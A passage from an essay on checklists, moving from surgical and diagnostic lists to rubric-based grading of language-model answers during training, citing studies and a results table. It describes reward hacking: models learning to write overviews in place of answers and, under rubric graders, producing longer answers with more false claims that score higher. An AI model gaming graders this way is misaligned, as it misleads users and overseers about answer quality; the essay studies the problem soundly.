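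The surgical checklist probably helps when teams that have been skipping effective precautions start taking them. There is much less reason to expect a benefit from just requiring a hospital to fill in the form.

### Lists for diagnosis

None of these studies tested lists for diagnosis, where the doctor has to make a judgement. A list of the causes of chest pain might remind a doctor to consider a torn artery, so here too a list could guard against forgetting something the doctor already knows. But the list can't show how strongly each finding supports each cause, which depends on the other findings. A normal heart tracing, for example, is less reassuring when the pain began only minutes ago.

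Such a list could also send more healthy patients for tests, so a trial would have to count false alarms as well as missed diseases.

### Grading answers by checklist

Developers of language models now use checklists, or rubrics, to grade answers during training. A reward model or model judge that grades on a vague overall impression can favour tidy layout. Developers hope to avoid this by grading answers against a set of narrower questions.

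In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) built checklists for 130,000 requests people had made to chatbots. Small models answered each request, some well and some badly. A larger model used the answers to identify ways they could fail and turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. For a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the questions were whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete.

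The larger model scored each answer 25 times on every checklist question, from 0 to 100, and took the average. A short program also checked items that a computer can verify exactly, such as the number of commas. The weighted average over all the items determined which of two answers the model in training should learn to prefer. When the larger model gave a single overall score instead, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0.

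The table shows the results for a small model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training and after training with either a leading reward model or checklists.

| Test | Before | Reward model (Skywork) | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all instructions followed) | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (instructions followed) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (wins against another model) | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
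| AlpacaEval (wins against another model) | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method in the study that improved the model on all of these tests and on a fifth. But the paper's title is too strong, because the reward model did better on the two tests of overall preference, including in versions that correct for length or style. The checklists did best on tests that count how many separate instructions an answer follows, which are close to being checklists themselves.

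In early trials, the model learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every list to check whether the response addressed the request directly, without padding, and in a suitable tone. This fix was sensible, but it depended on somebody reading the answers and noticing what the other items didn't cover.

### What falls between the items

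Viswanathan and colleagues define an acceptable answer as one that passes every item, but a weighted average doesn't enforce this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out the usual formula, in which *s* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight:

Reward = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

(Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. These count in the top sum but not in the bottom one, and the result can't go below 0 or above 1.)

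Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 4 points for the right dose and 1 point each for six easier things, such as naming the side effects and advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose and all six extras would score 6 out of 10, while one with the right dose and only one extra would score 5. A developer can prevent this by grouping criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any credit.

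No way of grouping the items helps when the rubric lacks the necessary one. An answer might pass one item by giving the standard dose of a drug and another by mentioning the patient's kidney disease, even though the disease means the patient needs a smaller dose. Somebody could add an item for that combination, but 26 items form 325 pairs, and nobody can foresee which pairs will matter in every answer.

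Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that grading with rubrics can reward worse answers. They trained the same small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using rubrics averaging about 26 items. One language model graded the answers during training, and a panel of three stronger ones from different companies graded them again afterwards.

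With a weak grader, the training scores rose much faster than the panel's. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly credited medical items near the start of training and 65% near the end. With a stronger grader, that share was between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the item required two things and the answer contained only one. In another sixth, the answer made the main claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification the item asked for. So a grader working item by item can overlook a missing reason or exception even when the rubric mentions it.

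The problem persisted with a stronger grader. After a model was trained on medical questions with this grader, judges using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's for 85.8% of questions. Judges from the same three companies who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original model's for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

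Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics contained. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an answer should include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and less than 9% to avoiding errors or unwanted material. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead. As training went on, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

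This is a correlation, and each version of the experiment had only one training run. Every judge was a language model, so the comparison without the rubric may have its own biases, perhaps against long answers. The lower marks for correctness are harder to explain by the judges' preferences. But the study doesn't measure how many failures involved the way facts in different items affected each other, and how many were simple errors that no item covered.

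Researchers are trying several fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in a rubric before training starts. It also describes *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step. This should make any single criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric.

### When a list is enough

The catheter steps suit a list much better than 3M's business goals did. Doctors knew all five steps in advance from research on infections. The steps depend little on one another, since clean hands help whether or not the doctor avoids the groin. A nurse can also see whether the doctor has washed. A business plan usually has none of these advantages, because its authors may not know what they have forgotten, its goals affect one another, and nobody can check today whether an advertisement will bring in customers next year.

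A list can express some dependence if its author writes the condition into an item. Under the surgical checklist, the team arranges extra intravenous access and fluids if the patient might lose at least 500 millilitres of blood. This works because surgeons have seen the problem many times and know what to do about it.

A list makes work more reliable only if checking an item involves something outside the list. A nurse who counts the sponges may find one missing, but a box marked "concerns discussed" can be ticked even if nobody spoke. Likewise, a program can count the commas in a model's answer, but a judge that finds a dose there still has to check whether it is correct.

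A good checklist item might even have helped with Columbia. Nobody could have written a checklist for that particular foam strike, but an item could have required anyone using Crater to record the size of the largest piece in the tests and the size of the piece being assessed. A manager would have found the difference hard to miss if the two numbers were side by side at the top of the page, though somebody would still have had to explain why it meant that NASA needed photographs.
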